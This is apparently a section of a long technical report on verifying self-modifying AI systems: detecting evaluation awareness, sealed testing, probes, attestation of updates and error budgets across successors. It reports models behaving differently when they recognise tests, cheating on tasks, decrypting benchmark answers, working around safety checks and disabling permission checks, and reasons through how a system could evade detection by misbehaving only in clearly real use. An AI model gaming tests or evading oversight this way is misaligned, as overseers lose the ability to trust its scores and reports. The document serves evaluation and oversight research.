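A model that can recognise a test could have a trigger without a saboteur planting one. If it behaved well whenever a task looked like a test, and only then, ε would be near 0 and δ near 1. Its score would be genuine but not valid in the psychologists' sense, because it would not measure what it is supposed to measure.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation was likely to come from a benchmark. The share of "test" answers gave each transcript a score. The study calculated how often a random test transcript would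 score higher than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

These figures measure what the models noticed when prompted. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, provided that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real transcripts came from public collections and may not resemble any company's traffic. All the judges rated transcripts by Claude models as more realistic, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores.

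Recognition at this level would not be enough to fool the institute reliably. Suppose a system altered its log in every task it took to be real. To have a 95% chance of getting through 3,000 test tasks without being caught, it could mistake a test for real work no more than about once in 58,000 tasks. A model that ranks a real transcript as more test-like than a test transcript 11% of the time seems far from that accurate. But the system could be more selective and misbehave only when the signs of real use were overwhelming, for example after months of consistent correspondence with a customer. An average over all pairs of transcripts gives little information about such extreme cases. A system that misbehaved in only a small share of the tasks it took to be real would also be harder to catch.

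Developers' own reports suggest that models often recognise their tests. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest. The card for Claude Mythos 5 added that such awareness, as Anthropic calls it, did not always appear in the model's words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator had already declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

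### Whether recognition changes the score

A model may recognise a test and still act as it would anywhere else. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, the statement has little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it as separate abilities.

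Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, shows why a model's words alone are poor evidence of whether it recognises a test. AI investigators carried out about 4,100 investigations of the model, most of them containing many conversations. Anthropic then used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language to examine transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version. In some cases the readouts described the situation as a test, but the model never mentioned this and behaved well. In others the readouts described the environment as fake, and the model took an unauthorised action. A model that recognises a test can therefore score worse than it would really behave, as well as better. Anthropic did not regard any of these patterns as a sign of significant misalignment.

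The system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, quantifies such cases on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, 43% of the audit transcripts reached that level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post's objection that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed or by how much is fair, because an outsider can't correct a score for a bias of unknown size and direction.

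A small experiment from the same week gives one estimate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to follow the rules, which is different from a model noticing a test by itself. And because the task was artificial even without the line, 34% may not be the rate in real use. But if recognising a test lowered the measured violation rate by the same factor of nearly five, a system measured at the institute's limit of 0.1% would actually break the rule in about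 0.5% of tasks.

A model can also appear less capable than it is by deliberately underperforming on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instance of it, but this evidence is weakened by the same system card's description of the model as among the most capable tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Recognising a test can also raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which a model asked to find obscure facts on the web recognised the test and decrypted its answers, and an enclave would still have signed the resulting score.

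### Testing on real work

The institute could make its tasks more realistic. Li and colleagues examined a method from OpenAI researchers, who take a real conversation, remove the last reply and let the model under test write a new one. This makes the test less artificial, but even replacing the last nine messages left traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies.

A more thorough remedy is to sample real work. A grading program inside the enclave that serves customers could pick finished tasks at random, check whether the system had altered its log, and release only the number of violations. The system would have no test to recognise, and the trigger would be as common in the sample as in use. When ε equals δ, Srivastava's bound for 3,000 tasks is at most about 0.003%, whatever the trigger. The rule of three would then apply to customers' tasks.

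Anthropic already does something like this for its own staff's use of its models. In the September card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks and, very rarely, starting helper programs with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A test of 3,000 tasks would have had about a 75% chance of missing behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 tasks. But the 0.01% figure depends on the monitor noticing such behaviour and on Anthropic reporting it.

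Sampling real work under seal would remove the need to trust the report, but it would still require a good monitor. Unlike a test in advance, it would count violations only after customers had suffered them. Customers would also have to let a program written or approved by the institute read their tasks. For a system that rewrites itself every week, the sample would be complete only when the version it describes was about to be replaced.

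### Whether text alone can show honesty

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that no amount of testing can verify a model's honesty if the tester sees only its text. By their unusual definition, an honest model gives the correct answer with high probability when a question has a verifiable one, and declines to answer when it doesn't.

The opening theorem concerns a model that sees only the question. Someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to give the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't. The model sees the same words in both cases, so it must respond with the same probabilities. It can't give the conclusion more than half the time and also decline more than half the time. The theorem is correct, but it shows only that a model can't respond to a difference it has no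 information about.

In the argument about verification, the model can look things up, and a supervisor with a limited checking budget rewards its answers. If checking a plausible invention would exceed that budget, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward whether the answer is true or false, so the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish the two. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each one sees only what the last one passed on.

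The conclusion depends on answers taking too much work to check. That is often the case when a customer asks something during a working day, and Mason and Anand say that they are concerned with supervision in use. An institute preparing a test can check answers more easily because it can write questions whose answers it already knows. Mason and Anand did this when they asked four small models 100 questions with known answers and 100 with no answer, such as questions about people who don't exist. They could then measure how often each model made something up.

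Mason and Anand's measurements also show that text carries some information. The models expressed the most confidence when they were inventing. Given a random pair of one correct answer and one invention, stated confidence ranked them correctly only 28% to 36% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who knew this could reverse the ranking and be right 64% to 72% of the time.

Honesty in the everyday sense means saying what one believes, and researchers can test part of this from text too. In a public test called MASK, testers ask a model for its view of a claim and then pressure it to say the opposite. Anthropic found with this test that Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself more often than other recent Claude models, mainly when it was instructed to state falsehoods that it judged to be harmless. The test would not catch a model that gave the same false answer both times. To catch one,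 the tester would need evidence about what the model represents internally, and Mason and Anand have a point here.

They also conclude that attestation doesn't help, because the owner decides which internal signals to release and so "the authority to make honesty attestable still rests with the owner." But the owner has similar authority in every scheme where a developer submits a private model for testing. A regulator or customer who can insist on a signed score can also insist that the signed program examine the model's internals.

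### Reading the activations under seal

One way to do this is to use a white-box probe, a small program (often just a weighted sum of activations) that signals when a model is in a particular internal state. The institute's enclave could run the probe at each step of the secret test and release a single number.

Even simple internal signals help detect invented answers. Mason and Anand recorded entropy, a measure of how widely each model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Comparing entropy distinguished an invented answer from a correct one about 76% of the time. When they could check only 30% of the answers, choosing them by entropy raised overall accuracy from 76% to 90%, while choosing the longest answers raised it to 88%. Entropy failed on citations, because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones. It is also unclear whether a developer could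 train a model to hide the signal.

Srivastava analyses a probe that detects the trigger. Let α₀ be the share of ordinary tasks in which the probe correctly gives no signal, and α₁ the share of trigger tasks in which it correctly gives one. The quality of the probe is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect probe. To estimate the risk in real use to within ε_R, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, Srivastava gives a sufficient sample size of

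(18 / (γ²ε_R²)) × ln(12/η).

With γ = 0.8, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and η = 5%, this comes to about 15,400 samples from real use and as many from the test. The formula doesn't contain ε, so the number of samples doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in the test. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the size of the institute's whole limit, would take 154 million samples from each.

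The comparison with black-box testing overstates the probe's advantage, because Srivastava lets the tester with a probe draw samples from real use but doesn't let the black-box tester do so. If the institute had such samples and a way to recognise violations, it wouldn't need a probe. It could grade about 185 real tasks and estimate the risk to within 10 percentage points with the same confidence.

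The proof also has a mistake. Its method for estimating how common the trigger is works. If the probe signals in a share *q* of tasks, the trigger is present in a share

(*q* − (1 − α₀)) / γ.

But the correction for how much harm the trigger does doesn't account for how common the trigger is. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time both on tasks with the trigger and on tasks without it. The trigger is present in 10% of tasks, and harm occurs in exactly those tasks. The true risk is then 10%, but with unlimited data Srivastava's estimate would converge to 1.2%. The sample-size formula therefore gives no guarantee about the risk, although a similar formula does hold for the frequency of the trigger.

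A probe is more useful for questions that outputs can't answer, especially whether a test is valid. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A sealed program could run the institute's 3,000 tasks once normally and once with such an adjustment, and release both counts of violations. If the system altered its log only in the adjusted run, the institute would have strong reason to distrust the clean score. Two clean runs would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the adjustment might not have worked.

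Srivastava's formula takes the quality of the probe as given, but the result depends heavily on it. The random triggers in the adaptive proof would leave no cluster in the activations for a probe to find. Estimating the frequency of rare behaviour also requires an extremely well-calibrated probe. With γ = 0.8, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimated trigger frequency by 1.25 points, more than twelve times the institute's limit. Because new weights can change what each activation represents, the institute would have to recalibrate the probe for every weekly version, for example on a copy that the developer had trained to have a known trigger.

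A probe departs further from the no-access condition than a sealed test of outputs does. The institute's staff would need to know enough about the model's structure to write the probe, and the developer would have to let the probe read and perhaps alter the model's activations. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover a probe's output too, but the developer would then see the probe, just as it sees the test tasks, and could train the next version to evade it.

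## What happens to the evidence when the system changes itself?

Suppose the institute holds a signed record that version 12 of the developer's system completed 3,000 tasks without altering its log. A week later the system rewrites itself and becomes version 13. The record is still genuine, but it contains version 12's digest, and version 13 has a different one because changing even one weight changes the digest. A customer whose software compares the digests will find no test result for version 13.

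Anyone who relies on digests alone must treat every new version as unknown, however small the change. This is inconvenient but safe. It is more dangerous when a system starts to behave differently while the digest on file still matches.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Hyperagents, an experimental system in which one AI agent rewrites both the agent that does the tasks and its own method of rewriting. Roesner and Kohno gave Hyperagents a benchmark that included tasks with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean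 benchmark. An instruction like this is ordinary text in the agent's files, so a digest of the weights would not reveal it.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Outsiders could not tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the instructions or the software around the model.

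Cesarano and Monperrus also warn that parts can depend on each other without any record of the dependence. For example, a prompt may rely on a particular model's answer format. If the developer replaces the model, the prompt's digest stays the same, but the prompt may no longer work as intended. A verifier that checks each part separately against an approved list can therefore accept a combination that nobody has tested.

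### What the digest has to cover

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offer a useful starting point for an inventory. They write version *k* of an agent as

*A*ₖ = (*M*ₖ, *H*ₖ; *E*ₖ),

where *M* is the model, *H* is the harness and *E* is the environment in which the agent works. The harness is everything that organises the model's work, including its workflows, memory, skills, tools and controls. They treat the mechanism that proposes and selects changes, the improver, as a further part that can itself change. For the developer's system, the inventory might look like this:

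| Part | A change that could affect behaviour | What to hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Another week of training | All weights, with their arrangement and compression settings |
| Adapters (small add-ons to the weights) | A new add-on for accounting tasks | The adapter and the model it belongs to |
| Program code | A new rule for deciding when a task is finished | The running program and its libraries |
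| Instructions and settings | A line telling the system to save disk space | The full text and every setting |
| Tools | Permission to delete files | Each tool's version and permissions |
| Memory | A note that long logs slow the work down | All notes and any searchable document store |
| Improver | A looser rule for keeping a rewrite | The update program and the acceptance test |

An attested program can hash each part of the system, label the results and hash them together into one digest for the whole version. If it also publishes the separate digests, the institute can see which parts have changed. The system must not be able to edit this program while it runs, or the program could report the old digests after the system rewrites itself.

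Memory is the hardest part. If the system writes a note after every task, the combined digest also changes after every task, and the version that the institute tested is soon replaced. The developer could start each task from the tested notes and discard any new ones, but the system would then learn nothing from its work. Another option is to treat the notes as part of the task instead of part of the version. The institute would test the system with many sets of notes from real use, and the result would cover the system when it has notes of that kind. The result would not cover a note unlike any in the sample, such as advice to trim the log.

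A digest can't specify the system's environment in advance. An attested program can record the web pages and e-mails the system reads, but the developer doesn't control what they will contain next week.

### Testing every successor afresh

The most direct way to keep the evidence current is to repeat the test on every version. This is practical for a small model that changes weekly, because the 3,000 tasks take about four hours on a single GPU and the developer can keep the previous version in service until the result arrives.

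The length of the test also limits how often the system may change. At four hours per test, one GPU can test six versions a day. If the system changed after every task, the institute would have to run 3,000 test tasks for each real one. The developer would have to release changes in batches, or the institute would need a reason to apply an earlier version's result to the new one. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad successor will pass by luck.

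### A signed record of the update

One possible reason is evidence of how the new version came about. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed their enclave system to record updates such as fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The attested program hashes the old model, the training settings, the training data and the new model, and the chip signs the result. In simplified form, the record for version 13 is

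*R*₁₃ = Sign(*h*(*M*₁₂), *h*(*P*), *h*(*D*), *h*(*M*₁₃)),

where *h* is the hash function, *P* is the procedure with its settings and *D* is the data. The record for version 14 must begin with the digest of version 13. A year of weekly updates gives a lineage of 52 records that leads back to a version the institute knows well.

A lineage makes it easier to trace a fault. Suppose the institute finds in December that the system alters its log. If the developer has kept the old versions, the institute can test one from the middle of the year, work out which half contains the change, and repeat the process within that half. Six tests can identify which of the 52 weekly updates introduced the fault, as long as the fault persisted once it appeared and was common enough for the tests to detect. The institute can then examine that week's data and settings.

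But one forged record breaks the chain. If somebody extracted the signing key of a machine the developer used in March, the ancestry of every later version becomes doubtful, and the institute has to test a version afresh and start a new lineage from it. Lineages are also rarely a single line, because a developer may merge two models or add an adapter that another company trained on a third company's data. Cesarano and Monperrus say that two established frameworks for recording how software was made, SLSA and in-toto, cannot represent such lineages.

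### Descent without equal behaviour

Schnabl and colleagues give a worked example of a lineage with only one link. In their preparation step, a signed pair of digests ties a full model to its 4-bit version. They write that a company could then deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the 4-bit version is "a valid approximation".

The signed pair proves only that one model was derived from the other, not that the two perform equally well. In the paper's experiment, the full model scored 7.5 points higher than the compressed one on the multiple-choice questions, though compression may not explain the whole gap.

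Equal scores before and after compression wouldn't prove that a model's behavior is unchanged. Suppose an artificial neuron adds three inputs, each equal to 1 and each with a weight of 0.4, and switches on when the sum exceeds 1. The sum is 1.2, so the neuron is on. If compression rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, the sum becomes 0 and the neuron stays off. If this neuron affected the output only when the model read a very long log, an ordinary test might never detect the difference. Real compression rounds much more finely, but a model has billions of weights, and small errors in them can add up.

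Training can change behaviour far more than compression does. Pu and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety. The latest version in a lineage could therefore break a rule that the first one followed, even if every record is genuine, every dataset is harmless and every procedure was approved.

A dataset's digest also reveals nothing about its contents. A sealed program could search the data for copies of the institute's secret test tasks, which would at least show whether the developer had trained on them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that training respected declared quotas for different kinds of data. Such checks work when somebody can define the unwanted data in advance, but they would help little against ordinary-looking examples that happen to make the system careless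 with its log.

### Attesting and proving a training run

Recording an update inside an enclave adds little running time for small models. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights in a processor enclave and one protected H100 GPU. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter. Recording added at most 2.27% to the running time. This figure excludes any slowdown from the enclave itself, because the comparison run also took place in one.

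Most of the work was hashing the data. Training usually reads its examples in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead turn each example and its position in the dataset into a large number, then multiply all these numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. The result is the same whatever order training reads the examples in. But swapping two examples on the disk would change it, because each number depends on the example's position.

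A second approach keeps the training outside the enclave and checks parts of it later. *Trusting What You Cannot See* divides a run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The company stores the intermediate numbers at the edges of each block and sends their digests to the customer. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and an enclave repeats only those. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, which links the separate checks. On a model with 14 billion weights, the record-keeping slowed training by 11–28%, depending on block size.

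Large-scale cheating is easy to detect this way. If a company falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten would expose it about 65% of the time. But a careful cheater would tamper with only one block, and the chance of detection would then equal the share of blocks checked. In one of the paper's examples, altering 10% of the weights at one step affects a single block, so the customer must check half of all blocks to have a 50% chance of noticing. Storage is also a burden, since at the reported rate, a run on 52,000 examples with the larger model would leave between 4.5 and 7.7 terabytes of intermediate numbers.

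The paper also assumes that the customer supplies the training data, whereas the institute would be checking an update trained on the developer's own data. The institute could confirm that the developer followed the declared procedure on a committed dataset, but would need other evidence of what that dataset contained.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a related division of labour for older GPUs that have no protection of their own. An enclave on the ordinary processor holds the current weights and the random numbers, hands the heavy calculations to the GPU, and repeats a random sample of them.

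Newer hardware weakens the case for such workarounds, because several GPUs can now share one protected area. Training with a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. The eight-GPU machine that Asad and Grunseid tested has 1,464 gigabytes, enough to train every weight of a model with roughly 90 billion weights, though the text being processed also takes up memory and lowers that limit. However, they measured only how the machine runs models, and the largest training runs use thousands of machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attestation of such distributed runs to future research, because nobody has worked out how to handle a few corrupted machines among many.

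Zero-knowledge proofs of training don't require trusting the chip maker, but they take far longer than attestation. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved updates to LoRA adapters for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each proof covers the model's prediction, the calculation of how each weight contributed to the error, and the resulting change to the adapter. For the smallest model, proving a step with one training example took 122 seconds, and committing to the numbers involved took another 156 seconds. At that rate, one pass through 52,000 examples would take a GPU about 167 days. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on a dataset of this size, with attestation, in about four and a half hours.

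| System | What the evidence covers | Largest language model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | A whole fine-tuning run in an enclave | 8 billion weights | 0.1–2.3% more time than the same run without records |
| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | A run outside the enclave, with sampled checks | 14 billion | 11–28% more time, plus storage and checking |
| Liao and colleagues | Each LoRA training step | 13 billion | 278–803 seconds per one-example step |
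| Akgül and colleagues | Each LoRA training step and the declared data | Not given with the headline figures | 17–31 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's result on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512-token text |

The speed that Akgül and colleagues report is hard to compare with the others because it comes without a model size. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains that software can fold the proofs of individual steps into one certificate, so the institute need not end up with thousands of separate proofs after a long run.

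In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to the finished weights, the institute then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. This proves nothing about how training went, although the name includes "proof of training". The computation required therefore doesn't depend on the length of the training run. The 131 seconds is a sum of separately timed operations on artificial numbers, and nobody has yet timed a complete proof. The method can also compare a new version with a committed older one, which suits a system with many successors. However, it only scores texts that already exist. It could show that version 13 assigns a higher probability to a transcript of log-tampering than version 12 did, but not how often either version tampers when it acts freely.

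### Committing every version to an independent body

A developer that compiles the record of a system's earlier versions only when asked could leave out embarrassing versions or invent respectable ones. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft written at MIRI about possible agreements between rival states, includes an illustrative rule that would make this harder. Developers would commit to every checkpoint, meaning every saved copy of a model during or after training, by sending only its digest to at least one independent body. They would do the same for the intermediate training data and the software around the model. A separate rule would require approval before any system goes into use, even inside the company, and a standard set of tests could be a condition of approval.

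Registering a digest of each checkpoint as it is made keeps the developer from changing the record later. If the body later picks a checkpoint at random, the developer must produce a file that matches the digest it registered months before. The inspection can take place in a sealed environment, so the weights remain secret. Before an inspection, the body can't tell whether a digest belongs to a working model or to a file of random numbers, so the rule works only if the developer expects to be challenged.

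The digests take up almost no space, but the files they are computed from are large. A model with 100 billion weights at 2 bytes each fills 200 gigabytes, so a year of weekly versions comes to about 10 terabytes. Training runs save checkpoints much more often than weekly. A developer that couldn't produce a checkpoint might blame a failed disk. Cankaya warns that a failed check could result from cheating, a hardware error or a bug, and wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate. The proposal, a working draft that invites corrections, doesn't solve the problem of unregistered versions.

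### Approving a range of changes in advance

US medical regulation already addresses a similar problem. Manufacturers want to retrain the software in some medical devices as new data arrives, and a full review of every update would take too long. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make changes that would otherwise need a new application, as long as they follow the plan.

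In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled software for three documents. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, and states the results an update must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

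A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review too. An update that fails its tests cannot be released under the plan. The law also guards against gradual drift in one respect. Manufacturers often win clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, they must compare theirs with the version that the FDA originally reviewed.

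A plan for the developer's system could allow a fixed program to retrain an adapter of limited size on finished tasks each week. It could rule out new tools and any change to the logging code, the hashing program or the acceptance test. Every successor would have to complete 3,000 new tasks without a violation, and the previous version would stay in service if the successor failed. Attestation could enforce much of this automatically, because the key that unlocks the customers' data would go only to an enclave whose signed records show an approved procedure and a passed test.

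The precedent has limits. Medical software usually has a narrow job, such as finding tumours in scans, and experts can say which answers were right. An office agent that can write programs and send e-mail does a much wider range of things, and even a small adapter can change much of its behaviour. The FDA can also inspect a manufacturer's records and premises. The medical scheme therefore shows that a regulator can approve changes in advance when it has legal powers over the company, which the institute lacks.

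### Is the update process itself reliable?

Anyone who approves a plan relies on both the current version and the process that produces its updates. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined how well published research supports claims about such processes. They collected papers on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes changes that help it make further improvements. By 17 October 2026 they had found 114 eligible studies, 90 of which used the term for their own system.

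Of those 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it. Only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and tested each outcome independently. In the others, a good result might reflect one lucky run. A regulator would want to know how often the process goes wrong, and a single run gives almost no information about that.

Evidence that the process itself had become better was rarer still. Twenty-six studies claimed this, and 23 reported some related comparison, but only four gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget. Chen and colleagues show why the starting system matters with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If a study tests the early improver on A and the later one on B, the later one appears far better, although the two are equally good.

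The exact percentages are uncertain. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and an independent human coder then checked a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements. In that sample, 45% of self-described recursive systems had properly separated tests and 14% had repeated runs. The sample is small, so the differences from 60% and 22% could be due to chance, but the coding errors are reason enough not to rely on the higher figures.

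These studies also mostly tested whether systems became more capable. Pu and colleagues find that research on reusable improvement methods has examined capability gains more closely than whether constraints survive and human intervention still works. They also point out that a change to the improver may invalidate earlier checks, so a plan the institute approved for one improver should lapse when the system rewrites that improver.

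### A fixed component around the changing model

The developer could also leave one component out of the weekly rewrites, such as the safety filter that Jin and colleagues attest. The agent whose replies it checks can then change any number of times without changing the filter's digest. Each reply comes with fresh evidence that the same filter processed it, so rewriting the agent doesn't invalidate this evidence.

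How much the filter achieves depends on the agent. Suppose 1% of an agent's draft replies are unsafe and the filter blocks 54% of these. Unsafe drafts that get through then make up 0.46% of all drafts. If 2% of a successor's drafts are unsafe and the filter still blocks 54% of them, the figure doubles to 0.92%, even though the filter is the same and the proofs are just as valid. It could rise further if the developer trained each version on replies that had passed the filter, since this would favour unsafe replies of the kind the filter misses.

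For the institute's rule, a fixed component could work better than a filter. The developer could route every action through an attested gateway that writes a log entry before carrying the action out and adds the entry to a running digest, as a security chip does with each layer of software at start-up. If the gateway regularly publishes the latest digest in a transparency log, nobody can remove or edit an entry that a published digest covers without causing a mismatch. The gateway would give the system no command for changing old entries, and would reject and count any attempt to change them. These protections would hold even if version 13 were less well behaved than version 12.

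This works only if the gateway is the system's sole route to the outside world and the system cannot rewrite it. The gateway also records actions but not the reasons for them, so a system could hide a harmful action by performing it in a form that looks routine in the log. The institute would know that the record was complete and unaltered, but someone would still have to read and interpret it.

### Checking each output

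Some outputs can be checked without knowing anything about the system that produced them. If a system reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. The answer is right whether it came from version 12, version 13 or a lucky guess. Checking it doesn't require hashing the system's weights or assuming that earlier answers resemble this one.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to much harder problems. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a similar method for software, called proof-carrying code. A supplier attaches a proof that a program obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Even if the developer's system rewrote itself every hour, customers could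 still safely accept any program whose proof passed, though the proof would cover only those rules. If the program were secret, an enclave could run the checker and sign the result.

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference don't have this advantage. They are tied to particular weights, and a valid proof can accompany a wrong answer.

Few behaviours allow this kind of check. Somebody has to state the requirement precisely, and the output has to contain enough information to decide whether it is met. "This program never writes to the log file" can qualify, but "this summary is fair to both parties" can't, because no formal definition of fairness covers every summary and the checker would need to know what the summary left out. Giving honest advice and working as hard as possible on a safety test can't be checked this way either. A proof also covers only the property it states, so a program with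 a valid proof that it never writes to the log file could still send the customer's files to a stranger.

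## Can repeated tests certify an endless line of successors?

Testing every new version afresh gives unacceptable versions repeated chances to pass by luck. The acceptance test is the rule that decides whether a successor may replace the current version. If it passes a successor that is in fact unacceptable, that is a false acceptance. Suppose the chance of this is 1% for each unacceptable successor. If the developer submits 100 of them and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

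1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The institute's test of 3,000 clean tasks is less strict than that, since a system just over the limit of 1 in 1,000 passes it about 5% of the time. If a developer submitted 52 such systems, one a week, the chance that at least one would pass is 93%. A developer that kept resubmitting a rejected version with trivial changes would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

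Acceptable successors add nothing to this risk, but the institute doesn't know in advance which ones are acceptable, so it has to plan as if none were.

### One error budget for all versions

The standard remedy is an error budget. The institute fixes the total risk it will tolerate, say 5%, and gives the test of version *n* a share α*ₙ* of it. Each test must be strict enough that an unacceptable version passes with probability at most α*ₙ*, whatever happened in earlier tests. The chance of at least one mistake is never more than the sum of the chances of each, so the chance of ever accepting an unacceptable version is at most 5%. Lu (2026) points out in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that this holds even if the tests are not independent. That matters because the developer can learn from each rejection.

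The shares can cover an endless line of versions if they shrink fast enough. For example, the fractions 1/(1 × 2), 1/(2 × 3), 1/(3 × 4) and so on add up to 1. With a 5% budget, version 1 then gets 2.5% and version 10 gets 0.045%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, first released in October 2025 and since revised) applies this idea to self-improving systems. Its scheme freezes the candidate and the current version, reserves the next share of the budget, and only then draws fresh test questions and compares the two versions on them. Failed and interrupted attempts also use up their shares, since otherwise a developer could keep retrying without using up the budget. The system must not be able to change the test program, the test data or the record of the budget. An attested program could help enforce this by entering each attempt in a transparency log before decrypting the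 questions.

Testers often look at the results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the chance of a false acceptance well above the stated level. Anytime-valid tests avoid the problem, and a betting game shows how. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and, at each question, bets a fraction λ of it that the candidate will do better than the current version. If *Xᵢ* is the difference between their scores on question *i*, on a scale from −1 to 1, the tester's money after *n* questions is

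(1 + λ*X*₁)(1 + λ*X*₂) … (1 + λ*Xₙ*).

If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore check the total after every question and accept the candidate once it reaches 1/α. With the shares above, the threshold is 40 units for version 1 and 2,200 for version 10.

### What the budgets cost in practice

Wu and colleagues first tried their scheme on a program for numerical integration that adjusts its own settings. They simulated 2,000 histories of 40 proposed changes each. When a quick comparison on eight problems was enough for acceptance, 76.5% of the histories included an accepted change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. A 5% test for each change, with no overall budget,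 also accepted no such changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget.

The two methods performed differently in a second simulation with noisier evidence. The plain test falsely accepted at least one change in 3–4% of histories, and the budget reduced this to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the changes that the budget kept from being falsely accepted had no effect, and the systems with a budget improved less.

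The budget slows improvement because later versions must pass stricter tests. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for a candidate whose average advantage is 0.10 on the scale from −1 to 1, using at most 512 comparisons. Their test would accept this candidate 24% of the time on the first attempt and under 5% of the time on the tenth. No other test with the same data and the same share of the budget could accept it more than 15% of the time on the tenth attempt.

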